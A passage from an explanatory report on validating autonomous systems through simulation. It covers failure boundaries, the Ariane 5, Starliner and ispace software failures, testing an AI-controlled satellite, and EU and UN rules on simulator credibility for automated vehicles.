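| 0 | returns | returns | returns | returns | returns |
| 0.2 | returns | returns | returns | returns | fails |
| 0.4 | returns | returns | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.6 | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |

At a current of 0.4, the outcome changes somewhere between detours of 200 and 400 metres. The tester tries 300 metres (returns), then 350 (fails), then 325 (returns), so the boundary is between 325 and 350 metres. Three more runs locate the boundary at a current of 0.2 to within 25 metres, for a total of 26 runs. Testing every 25 metres at all four currents would take 132. Halving the interval works here because each current has at most one boundary. With six parameters and an unknown number of boundaries,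 the tester needs something like the Gaussian process.

If the real battery lasts 2,299 seconds, 5% less than the simulated one, a live test in still water without a detour doesn't reveal the error, because the mission takes only 2,000 seconds and succeeds. A test with the longest detour and strongest current doesn't reveal it either, because the mission fails with both batteries. But with a 300-metre detour and a current of 0.4, the mission takes 2,400 seconds, so the vehicle returns in simulation and runs out of power in reality.

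Results near a boundary are also the most affected by chance. If the battery's life varies between missions with a standard deviation of 24 seconds, that 2,400-second mission fails about 20% of the time even when the simulator predicts the average correctly, so a single live failure would be weak evidence that the simulator is wrong. The tester would learn more by measuring how long the battery lasts than by recording only whether the vehicle returned. The Department of Defense advises comparing the spread of live and simulated results as well as their averages.

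Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, reports this kind of variation in simulations of an underwater vehicle. Small errors in the vehicle's estimated position could greatly change when it decided to return home, so repeated runs of one scenario ended differently. The boundary between success and failure then becomes a band in which the probability of success, *p*, falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is greatest when *p* is 0.5, so testers can find the middle of the band by looking for scenarios whose results vary most between runs. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, also address missions in which sensor errors, the environment and the vehicle's decisions vary at random.

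Mullins's team used the method to design field tests with a real underwater vehicle at the US Navy's test site in Keyport. The tests covered five boundaries, including one for entering a forbidden area and one for abandoning the mission.

### Software that can't be hurried

A search like this is practical only if simulated runs are fast. The Department of Defense describes fast simulations that could cover trillions of scenarios, but warns that some autonomy software may work properly only in real time. For example, a planner might have a tenth of a second to search for the best route. If the simulated clock runs ten times as fast on the same processor, the planner has only a hundredth of a second of real time and may choose a worse route. The test would then assess decisions that the software would not make in the real vehicle.

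At normal speed, one computer can simulate eight three-hour underwater missions a day. A hundred computers would take almost three and a half years to simulate a million. Training can require even more simulated time than testing. Heron's developers say Falco learned from at least 4 billion training examples. If each example covered one fiftieth of a second, that would be two and a half years of continuous flying.

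Mullins suggests training a neural network to imitate the slow software's decisions, then using this faster copy to search for boundaries. Like the Michigan team's stand-in driver, the copy may lack a fault that the original has. Testers should therefore run the original software on the most promising scenarios, and on some where the search found no boundary, before a live test.

### Measuring improvement between versions

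The Department of Defense also recommends plotting failures, wrong decisions or losses of control against time, as engineers do when they track the reliability of new equipment. One common *growth curve* is

N(t) = λ × t^β

where N(t) is the number of failures in the first *t* hours of testing, and λ and β are constants that engineers fit to the data. If β is below 1, failures are becoming less frequent.

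Suppose safety pilots take over from an AI 10 times in the first 20 hours and a total of 20 times in the first 80. Takeovers doubled while hours quadrupled, so β is 0.5. The current rate is the slope of the curve, β × N/t = 0.5 × 20/80, or one takeover every 8 hours. The average since testing began is one every 4 hours, which makes the latest software look worse than it is. If the trend continues, the rate will fall to one every 16 hours by hour 320.

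That forecast assumes the tests stay equally difficult, and the Department of Defense cautions that most growth models do not account for changes in the environment. The X-62A's exercises became more complex as the programme went on, according to Sandboxx. The takeover rate in such a programme could stay the same even if the AI improved considerably. Flying more often near performance boundaries would also raise the rate, even if the software did not change. To distinguish changes in the AI from changes in the tests, testers can fly a small, fixed set of standard exercises with every major version and plot those results separately.

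## Spacecraft that passed simulation and failed in flight

A safety pilot can take over the X-62A, and engineers can fly it again the next day. A rocket or lunar lander usually gets its first full live test on the mission itself, so its developers depend more on simulation. Ariane 5 in 1996, Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2019 and a lunar lander from the Japanese company ispace in 2023 had all gone through many simulated tests before software faults spoiled their flights. In each case, the simulations left out something needed to trigger the fault, so running them more often would not have helped. A single run that included the missing element would probably have revealed the fault.

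### Ariane 5: a stand-in for the navigation unit

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its maiden flight on June 4, 1996. It navigated with an inertial reference unit, which measures rotation and acceleration and calculates the rocket's orientation and velocity. A second unit with identical hardware and software served as a backup. The software came almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives this sequence of events:

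1. A routine for aligning the unit before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 had no use for it.
2. The routine calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number went over the limit.
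3. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air tore it apart.

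Before the flight, engineers had run many closed-loop simulations of the whole trajectory, including some with disturbed atmospheric conditions and failed equipment. These simulations used much of the rocket's real electronics, but specially written software replaced the two inertial units. The manufacturer had tested the real unit separately, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification.

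On the planned trajectory, the real units would have shut down every time, but the stand-in kept working because it lacked the faulty conversion. Ten thousand successful runs, even with varied wind or engine thrust, would have supported a claim of fewer than 3 failures in 10,000 for the simulator, when the real probability of failure was close to 1.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that engineers could have exposed the fault by feeding the real unit artificial acceleration signals for the predicted flight while a turntable rotated it. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the recorded trajectory, and the software failed just as it had in flight. A software-in-the-loop test of this unit would therefore have been enough to expose the fault.

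### Starliner: a mission tested in segments

Boeing launched Starliner without a crew on December 20, 2019, to dock with the International Space Station. The capsule set its clock from the computer of its Atlas V rocket but read the time too early in the countdown, so the clock was 11 hours off, according to SpaceNews. After leaving the rocket, Starliner skipped the engine burn that should have put it into a stable orbit, because by its clock the time for the burn had long passed. Radio interference delayed ground controllers' attempts to command the burn. By then the capsule had used too much propellant to reach the station, and it landed two days after launch.

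Boeing had divided the mission into segments for testing because a continuous simulation from launch to docking took more than 25 hours, its programme manager John Mulholland said in Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*. The joint test with the rocket's operator, United Launch Alliance, ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. That test used real electronics, which Boeing had loaded with the flight software and sent to United Launch Alliance's site in Denver, Aerospace America reports. Mulholland said the test would have revealed the fault if it had run a number of minutes longer, past the burn.

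Repeating the launch segment could not reveal the fault, because the run always stopped before anything depended on the clock. Repeating a later segment would not necessarily reveal it either, because a test that starts after separation needs a clock setting, and if testers supply the correct one, they remove the fault before the run begins.

While the capsule was in orbit, engineers checked the rest of the software and found a second fault. Before re-entry, Starliner discards its service module, which fires thrusters to move clear of the crew capsule. The thruster controller had a table of thrusters and valves for the joined spacecraft, but lacked the one it needed after separation. The service module could have hit the capsule and damaged its heat shield. Paul Hill, a member of NASA's safety panel, saw "the potential for catastrophic spacecraft failure", according to Aviation Week's *Starliner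 Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software*.

The test of that software had used an emulator, a simulated copy of the controller, because the real one was in New Mexico for thruster firings. The emulator had the wrong table too, so repeating the test would have produced the same false pass. The real controller was back in the laboratory by the time of the flight, and engineers reran the separation sequence with it, found the fault and sent a correction to the capsule before re-entry. Of the three cases, this one gives the best evidence that the missing test was practical, because Boeing ran it during the two-day flight.

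### ispace: a new landing site

On April 26, 2023, Japan time, ispace's lander began its descent from about 100 km above the Moon. Its software estimated altitude from an inertial unit and corrected the estimate with a laser rangefinder. The estimate and the laser's readings agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground dropped away and the measured altitude jumped by about 3 km. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and stopped using the laser's readings (ispace, 2023).

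A filter of this kind can keep rejecting correct readings once its estimate is wrong. Suppose it rejects any reading more than 1 km from the current estimate. If the estimate is 2 km and the laser correctly measures 5 km, the filter rejects the reading. The estimate stays uncorrected, so the filter also rejects the next reading, which is still about 3 km from the estimate.

At the scheduled landing time, the software calculated that the lander was on the surface, but it was still about 5 km up. The lander kept descending at less than 1 metre per second, and at that speed it would have needed at least 83 minutes to land. It ran out of propellant first and hit the ground at more than 100 metres per second, according to SpaceNews.

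ispace had simulated many landings, but it had originally planned to land on Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. It changed the site after the main design review in February 2021. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports that the company settled on Atlas only a month before the launch in December 2022. By ispace's own account, the simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route.

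Thousands more simulated landings on the old plain, with different sensor noise or engine thrust, would never have produced a 3 km step in altitude, but one simulated descent over a map of the new route probably would have. According to Mehta, the simulations already used real terrain data, so running this test seems to have required changing the map more than changing the simulator.

### Four kinds of omission

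| Tests before the failure | What they left out | Kind of omission | Test that would have exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, whole-flight simulations | The real inertial units or their software | Missing component | Real unit or its software in the simulated flight |
| Ariane 5, tests of the inertial unit | The new rocket's trajectory | Wrong input range | Real unit with signals for that trajectory |
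| Starliner, joint launch test | The effect of the rocket's clock on a later burn | Missing interaction | The same test, continued past the burn |
| Starliner, separation test | The real thruster controller | Missing component | The same sequence with the real controller |
| ispace, landing simulations | The terrain on the new route | Change made after testing | Simulated descent along the new route |

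More varied runs can correct only one of these omissions, the wrong input range. If ispace had drawn its simulated terrain at random from the whole Moon, some descents would have crossed crater rims, and the fault might have appeared before the company chose the Atlas landing site. Random variation can't add a component that the simulation lacks or connect two segments that testers run separately.

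A change made after testing is harder to notice because the earlier results remain correct for the conditions they covered. ispace's simulations may have been good evidence about landing on Lacus Somniorum. Ariane 4's flights were good evidence about the inertial unit on a trajectory that kept the number within its limit.

Ariane's automatic shutdown and ispace's filter were safeguards against broken hardware, but the first disabled working equipment and the second ignored it. Ariane's designers had assumed that a failure would be random and affect one unit, leaving the backup to take over. Because the two units ran identical software on identical inputs, both failed. Tests that break a sensor and check whether the safeguard responds can't reveal this weakness. Testers also need to supply correct but unusual readings and check that the safeguard doesn't disable or ignore the sensor.

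### Building evidence without a full live test

After the Starliner flight, NASA and Boeing's review team made 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation. NASA's announcement, reproduced in *CST-100 Update* (2020), lists an end-to-end "run for record" before every flight, with as much flight hardware as possible. Boeing committed to running simulations from launch to docking and from undocking to landing. A 25-hour run takes up little of a programme that lasts years, but it is long enough that engineers can make only a few, so they still need short segments to try out many variations. The long run checks that the right clock reading, position and settings carry over from each segment to the next.

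Including flight hardware can make a simulation worse in some respects. Ariane's engineers planned to connect the real inertial units, but dropped the idea in 1992. The artificial signals would have been too imprecise for judging navigation accuracy, and the unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond while the simulation used 6. Engineers could also make a software model fail on command, but not the real unit. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it better to sacrifice some precision and test whether the whole system worked together. Separate calculations could establish navigation accuracy. A project can also use both, testing equipment failures with the model and complete flights with the real unit.

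Engineers can't reproduce some conditions of spaceflight together on the ground, so they test parts of the problem. Gill, Gurecki and colleagues describe this for NASA's Artemis lunar missions in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*. Engineers can't test the docking of two complete spacecraft under Earth's gravity, but they can use a rig to push the docking mechanisms together from different angles. They then put the measured forces into a computer model of the full spacecraft. For tests of approach and navigation, Hobbs and colleagues suggest using robotic arms to move mock satellites at a reduced scale. If 1 metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in space, a positioning error of 1 cm represents 10 metres, so the setup severely tests how the software handles noise.

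A partial test is useful only if it reproduces the condition that matters. Some of Starliner's thrusters lost thrust on its first crewed flight in 2024, and engineers fired a similar thruster on the ground to find out why. They started with the firing patterns for a normal return, then reproduced the loss of thrust by using longer and more frequent pulses to get closer to the heat in flight, according to Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024). Better software tests would not have removed the risk of overheating. The Space Review reports that tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that temperatures could exceed the qualified limits, and that thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights.

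Emulators need checking too. In a final ground test of the space station's American laboratory module, engineers powered up the whole module and loaded its computers as heavily as they could, and the main computers crashed. Gill and colleagues trace the crash to the software laboratory, which had inaccurately simulated the data traffic between the computers and other equipment. Engineers corrected the flight software before launch. Ideally, a separate team builds the emulator from measurements of the hardware, because a team that works from the same documents as the software's developers may copy their mistakes. The best time to compare an emulator with the real equipment is before launch, while both are on the ground.

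Gill and colleagues also recommend that someone independent assess every software change made after the last full test and decide which tests to repeat. This rule would have been too narrow for Ariane and ispace, because Ariane's rocket and ispace's landing site had changed while the software stayed much the same. A new trajectory, route or payload should prompt the same assessment.

That assessment is easier if the software's limits are written down. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every assumption the code makes about its input values and state all restrictions on using the equipment. An engineer who knew that one variable had to stay below 32,767 could have checked that limit against the new trajectory without running a simulation. For ispace, the equivalent limit would have been the largest sudden change in altitude that the filter would accept.

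### A neural network tested in orbit

Hobbs and colleagues combine several of these methods in a framework for testing spacecraft controlled by AI. Software moves from a simple simulation to a detailed one, then to the flight processor, then to a setup with real control hardware, and finally to orbit. Every stage before orbit is a closed-loop test, whereas traditional spacecraft tests often replay recorded data.

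The researchers tried the framework on a neural network that pointed a small satellite. The network had to aim a sensor in a given direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with control hardware. The processor tests showed that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. They also exposed an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands.

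Even if eight tests all passed, the failure probability could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. But one test with the right components is enough to reveal a fault that appears on every run, such as Ariane's. Simulation can be run thousands of times, so it is better suited to finding faults that depend on rare combinations of conditions.

In orbit, the satellite kept the sensor away from the Sun, and its orientation usually stayed within 5 degrees of the simulated one. The largest differences came just after big turns. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position. It therefore shows that the models were accurate for this manoeuvre, but it was not a forecast. There is also usually time to correct an error in pointing a satellite, whereas a lander that misjudges its altitude may have no time to recover. Hobbs and colleagues consider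 the risks of pointing manageable compared with those of controlling a spacecraft's path.

The framework therefore adds protection during flight. A *watchdog* program predicts when the network is about to perform badly. When the researchers ran theirs on the flight data, its prediction of the network's performance began to fall about 350 seconds before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement. Separate guardrails, a form of runtime assurance, can change or replace unsafe commands, but the researchers have yet to publish how well theirs worked. The Ariane and ispace failures suggest that such protections should be tested as thoroughly as the software they monitor, since a guardrail that relied on ispace's altitude estimate, for example, would have detected no problem.

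### Does hindsight make the missing test look obvious?

Mulholland admitted that Boeing's tests had gaps but denied that the team had taken shortcuts. He said the team had done "an abundance of testing" and that the right test was easy to see once the error was known. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board similarly noted that reviews in such a programme deal with thousands of potential problems and that design errors of this type are hard to detect.

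A hypothetical example shows why this objection has some force. Suppose a project has 300 known differences between its tests and the flight, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hiding a fatal fault. The chance that at least one does is 26%, but removing any single difference lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Investigators can focus on the difference that caused a failure, but the engineers had to choose among all 300 before anyone knew which one mattered.

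But the gaps are not equally important, and engineers can rank many of them in advance. Gill and colleagues propose recording every difference between test and flight, scoring it, and estimating its possible effects on the crew and the mission. Losing both inertial units meant losing Ariane 5, so their absence from the simulation would have ranked high. The project team had recognised the importance of including them before it changed its mind. ispace knew it had changed the landing site, and simulating the descent over the actual route is an obvious precaution, even to someone who knows nothing about the filter.

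The argument that the fault was obvious only in hindsight is stronger for Starliner's clock. Mulholland said the team had not recognised how much depended on the clock, so a list of known gaps might have given it a low score or left it out. A routine end-to-end run would still have caught the fault, because such a run doesn't require anyone to guess which connection between segments will fail.

The three failures can't show how often such omissions lead to disaster, because missions that succeed despite them rarely get a public inquiry. Correcting a known omission also doesn't rule out others. ispace changed its software and chose the approach to its next landing site carefully, but its second lander also crashed, in June 2025, as Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon* reports.

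## When vehicle regulators accept simulated evidence

The engineers on those missions largely chose for themselves which differences between simulation and flight to accept. A company that wants to sell driverless cars in the European Union has to defend such choices to an approval authority, which assesses each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The European Commission accepts simulation as part of the evidence if the manufacturer can show that its simulator is credible. But the manufacturer also sets how far the simulator may differ from reality, which is the most important number in that demonstration. In June 2026 a United Nations forum voted for two sets of rules that could spread a similar approach to most large car markets.

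### What the manufacturer has to document

The Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, include a *credibility assessment* for simulators (Annex III, Part 4). The manufacturer writes a "simulation handbook", which the authority reviews. The assessment defines the range of tests in which simulated results can count.

Much of the handbook consists of records. The manufacturer must keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for the approval, describe what changed between versions, and link each result to the version and settings used. If a model uses random numbers, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight team would have struggled to meet this requirement because its simulated fights could end differently on different computers.

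The Commission also asks about staff, because someone who doesn't know a simulator's limits can misuse a good one. The manufacturer has to show that the people who validate the simulator and those who run tests with it are suitably trained, under the quality-management standard ISO 9001 or something similar. The text is confusing where it says that the authority "may not substitute its judgment" about this expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this means the authority must form its own view, but the drafters may well have meant that it must not overrule the manufacturer.

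The handbook must also explain where the real-world measurements came from, how noisy they are, and how engineers used them to tune the simulator. The Commission doesn't explicitly require one set of measurements for tuning and another for checking. An authority should ask for this, since a simulator usually matches the data used to tune it, as the Michigan team's simulated roundabout matched the crash rate in police records.

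The manufacturer then states what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where it stops being reliable. It also lists the scenarios in which it compared the simulator with reality. These have to be sufficient to ensure that the simulator performs "in the same manner" in scenarios outside the list, which is a demanding requirement for any list.

The scrutiny a tool gets depends on how badly an error could hurt someone and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system, so not every tool needs the full assessment. In doubtful cases, the assessor decides.

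The next step is verification. Engineers check the code and its numerical errors, and try a wide range of inputs to find any that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. They also run a *sensitivity analysis*, changing one parameter at a time by a small amount to learn which ones affect the result most and so need the most careful measurement.

### From braking distance to safety margin

The last steps compare the simulator with reality and turn the remaining uncertainty into a safety margin. An invented example of emergency braking on a dry road shows how this could work. If a car travels at speed *v*, its brakes take *t* seconds to act, and it then slows at a constant rate *a*, it stops after

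stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the simulator gives a stopping distance of 6 + 25 = 31 metres. The manufacturer has set a tolerance of 5%. Its 20 stops with a real car on a test track average 32 metres. The simulated distance is 3.1% too short, so the simulator passes.

The sensitivity analysis shows that a 5% longer delay adds 0.3 metres, while a 5% weaker deceleration adds 1.3 metres. The team therefore measures the deceleration especially carefully. Suppose that it still varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second squared, and the delay with one of 0.03 seconds. These change the stopping distance by about 0.94 and 0.6 metres. If they are independent, the combined standard deviation is

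√(0.94² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.1 metres

To cover 95% of stops, the manufacturer allows 1.645 standard deviations, or 1.8 metres. It adds 1 metre because the simulated car stops that much too early, for a total margin of 2.8 metres. A simulated car that stops 2 metres short of a stalled lorry now fails, even though it did not hit the lorry. The engineers can make the software brake sooner or test that case on the track.

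The Commission asks manufacturers to separate uncertainty that better knowledge could remove from variation that will always remain. Here, a better brake model could remove the 1-metre error, but tyres and brakes will always perform slightly differently from one stop to the next.

The margin also changes with speed. At 30 metres per second, if the error lies in the deceleration, the simulated car stops 2.25 metres too early. This 3.3% error is still within the tolerance, but the same calculation now gives a margin of about 6 metres. A manufacturer that kept the 2.8-metre margin from the slower tests would pass some cars that hit the lorry.

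A good brake model is only one part of the simulator. If the simulated camera detects the lorry 0.2 seconds sooner than a real one would, a simulated car travelling at 20 metres per second has 4 more metres in which to stop, which is more than the whole margin. The Commission lets manufacturers validate the vehicle model, the sensor models or the complete system, in whatever combination suits the simulator. But *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that engineers still need methods for working out the credibility of a whole simulator from the credibility of its parts.

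### Who decides what

| Question | Manufacturer | Approval authority |
|---|---|---|
| How far may the simulator differ from reality? | Sets a tolerance and justifies it | Reviews the justification |
| Which scenarios test the simulator? | Chooses and lists them | Reviews the list |
| Does the simulator match reality? | Makes the comparison | Reviews it, and may run physical tests |
| How large is the safety margin? | Sets it | Reviews it |
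| Which live tests does the car undergo? | Declares the system's limits | Chooses the test parameters, and conducts or witnesses the tests |

The Commission has good reason to set no maximum tolerance. An error of 1 metre hardly matters when a car is following 80 metres behind another, but in a car park it could determine whether the car hits a child. But a manufacturer can then pick a tolerance that its simulator already meets. The simulator in the example would have failed with a limit of 2%, while one that stopped the car 3 metres too early would have passed with a limit of 10%.

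The authority can reject a weak justification, but it works mainly from the manufacturer's own documents. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* compares five approaches to credibility, including this one and a NASA standard, and criticises them for relying largely on self-reported information. The problem is worse when a manufacturer buys part of its simulator from a supplier, because the Commission then asks the manufacturer to explain why it trusts that part, and an explanation is weaker evidence than an independent test.

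The Commission also doesn't ask how often tests passed in simulation are failed in reality, which is the quantity *b* in the GoMentum calculation. Its suggested measures include detection rates, positions, speeds and the moment when braking begins. A simulator can be accurate on all of these and still give many false passes if many runs end close to the pass/fail limit. An authority could estimate *b* by using its power to run physical tests on a random sample of the simulated passes.

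From October 2022, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW worked through every step of the method with the Commission's research centre and Siemens, which sells simulation software, using automated valet parking as the example. They summarised the results in a handbook for manufacturers.

An approval can't rest on simulation alone, however good the simulator. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on public roads, except those outside the car's operating conditions. The tests include a stationary vehicle that comes into view when the car ahead swerves, which is the rare scenario that contributed most to the total in the earlier risk table. They also include instructions from roadside officers and temporary access restrictions, which resemble the situations behind Waymo's recalls of November 30, 2026.

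These tests can expose a gross fault or a scenario that the simulator handles badly, but they are too few to establish a low failure rate. Evidence of a low rate has to come from simulation or a long record on the road, so the quality of the handbook matters even though the authority also sees the car drive.

### What changed in March 2026

The European Commission did not change the credibility assessment when it amended the regulation in March 2026. The main addition, Annex V, covers automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. EU law has so far limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. The Commission wants to lift that limit for valet parking first, and Annex V sets the technical requirements it considered necessary before doing so.

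While parking itself, a car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or objects that cut in, cross or stand in its path. The general rules, by contrast, treat some cut-ins as too sudden for any car to avoid. The parking tests place an obstacle behind a curve, at the top and bottom of a ramp, and in the parking space.

Here the authority sets the pass and fail criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the safety distance and the smallest road user that the car can detect. That last choice matters because a car that stops for a dummy the size of a six-year-old may still miss a toddler.

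The other changes are small. The Commission revised a few definitions, replaced a diagram of distances at turns and crossings, and reworded the manufacturer's duty to make safety arrangements with its suppliers and other contractors.

### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, has written two versions of its automated driving rules because its members belong to two different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, which the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. Under that agreement, one country's authority approves a vehicle type and the other participating countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada.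 The GTR is a template that has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

The technical requirements are largely the same. The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Unlike the EU regulation, the UN rules also cover cars that drive themselves only in some situations and otherwise need a driver to take over.

Manufacturers must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, then combine the results in a safety case, a structured argument of the kind Waymo also uses. In the braking example, the manufacturer might claim that the car avoids stationary vehicles at up to 72 km/h on dry roads. It would support this with simulated runs that leave the 2.8-metre margin, evidence that the simulator is credible, and a smaller number of real stops. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters chose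 to rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria.

Here too, manufacturers must justify the simulator itself. A late change to the GTR, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires them to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limits. Under the draft, authorities judge whether simulations and other test environments are suitable and may require demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

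An assessor can also run *confirmatory tests*, which check whether the car behaves as the safety case claims. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed text explaining how to choose them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the scenarios would depend on the car's operating conditions and the claims in its safety case, and some tests could be virtual. A virtual test can reveal a failure in a scenario that the manufacturer left out. But if it runs on the manufacturer's own simulator, it can't reveal an error in that simulator, such as the wrong table in Boeing's emulator.

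Manufacturers may also leave out whole situations, as Waymo did in its scenario library. SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed letting authorities point out missing scenarios and request evidence about them, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

After a car goes on sale, its manufacturer must monitor how it performs and report serious events to the authorities. The car must also carry a recorder for safety-relevant data, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports.

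### Are the UN rules in force?

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, established GTR No. 26 as a template by consensus on June 24, 2026, and three others abstained.

The forum voted for UN Regulation No. 185 in the same week, and the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on July 30. The Regulation will count as adopted on January 30, 2027, six months later, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. It would enter into force that day, except in countries that have objected or said they don't intend to apply it yet. UN News had expected this to take about a month.

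The guidance on how to interpret both texts will come later; WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). An authority could therefore receive its first application under the Regulation before there is agreed guidance on what counts as good evidence. Two authorities might require quite different evidence for similar simulators. Because other countries would recognise both approvals, a manufacturer would have a reason to apply to the less demanding authority.

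### How good is good enough?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, supported the GTR but called its rules on simulators "extremely prescriptive". It objected that the rules cover even the qualifications of individual staff but give no benchmark for sufficient validation. A manufacturer could therefore follow every procedural rule without knowing when it had tested enough. The Alliance also doubted that outside assessors have the technical capacity to judge a driving system across the full range of real situations.

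The second complaint, about the missing benchmark, is stronger. Staff training doesn't determine whether a 5% error is acceptable, though it is reasonable to check, since a skilled team is more likely to notice when a simulator is being used outside its valid range. A benchmark would have to depend on how the result is used, for example by limiting how many of the tests passed in simulation may fail on the track.

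ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization, could make assessments more consistent. It qualifies a simulator by its performance, its development and its use. In the braking example, performance concerns whether the simulated car stops where the real one does. Development concerns how engineers built and checked the brake model, which affects how far to trust it at speeds nobody measured. Use concerns whether testers kept to dry roads and applied the margin. The specification has no legal force of its own, so an authority would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

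Regulators are discussing similar questions for other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that participants at a May 2026 workshop wanted virtual testing to remain an alternative to physical testing, and that they had not yet agreed on safety margins, levels of credibility or the skills auditors need.

### China and the United States

China plans a mandatory national standard. Its representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the Chinese rules build on the draft GTR but add further, more detailed provisions. More detail could help manufacturers know whether they comply, but it could also tie them to tests that suit current designs better than later ones.

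In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority has to approve a simulator before a car goes on sale. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. NHTSA can investigate and seek recalls once problems appear, as in the Waymo cases.

The American vote for the GTR does not change this by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of a new GTR, and to explain in writing if it finds that it can't. The Alliance sees a legal obstacle, because federal standards have to be objective and measurable, and nobody has yet defined how to measure a "competent and careful human driver". Waymo's model of an attentive driver is one attempt to do so.

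### Uncertainty left for public roads

One critic, Eriksson, objected in November 2026 that approval leaves uncertainty to be resolved on public roads. This is true of all the rules described here. An authority approves a car based on simulated results with an estimated margin, a limited number of live tests and a promise to monitor the rest. Other road users, who were not asked for their consent, then share the risk that the estimate was wrong.

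The main argument for the approach is that waiting would not remove the uncertainty. Kalra and Paddock showed that proving a low death rate by driving would take hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. If the new cars are safer, a long delay would also mean more deaths. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, accepts the UN rules on similar terms, as the start of an evolving framework rather than final proof that the technology works.

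This argument depends on monitoring that works quickly. Under the EU rules, manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay and certain other problems within a month. Once a year, they must also show that the cars perform consistently with the assessment made before approval. If the simulator predicted one injury crash per 5 million km and the cars have one per million km, the difference should appear in the annual report.

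By a rough calculation, an authority that monitors injury crashes could recognise within about a month that new cars are twice as dangerous as human drivers. Suppose a manufacturer sells the full 1,500 cars and each drives 50,000 km a year, for a combined 47 million miles a year. At the rate in Waymo's human benchmark, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 15 such crashes in a month. Cars that are twice as dangerous would have about 30, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The authority would therefore detect the problem after about 15 additional injury crashes. Deaths are much too rare to reveal it that quickly. At the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about one death every two years over the same annual mileage.

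Monitoring is also less reliable for faults that haven't yet hurt anyone. The EU's list of reportable events doesn't include traffic violations without a collision, such as driving past a stopped school bus. Manufacturers must report a newly discovered scenario within a month if they change the car to deal with a significant and unreasonable risk, but they have to recognise that risk first.

Eriksson's objection is therefore a good reason to limit how many cars go on sale before the evidence improves. With 50 cars instead of 1,500, the same evidence would take 30 months to collect and would involve just as many crashes. But while the authority then investigates, the smaller fleet would cause one additional injury crash every two months, compared with 15 a month for the larger fleet. Without the 1,500-car limit, a fault in a valet-parking system could be in many more vehicles before anyone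 notices it, although most of the resulting crashes should be milder at 30 km/h or less.

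## Language-model agents in simulated workplaces and networks

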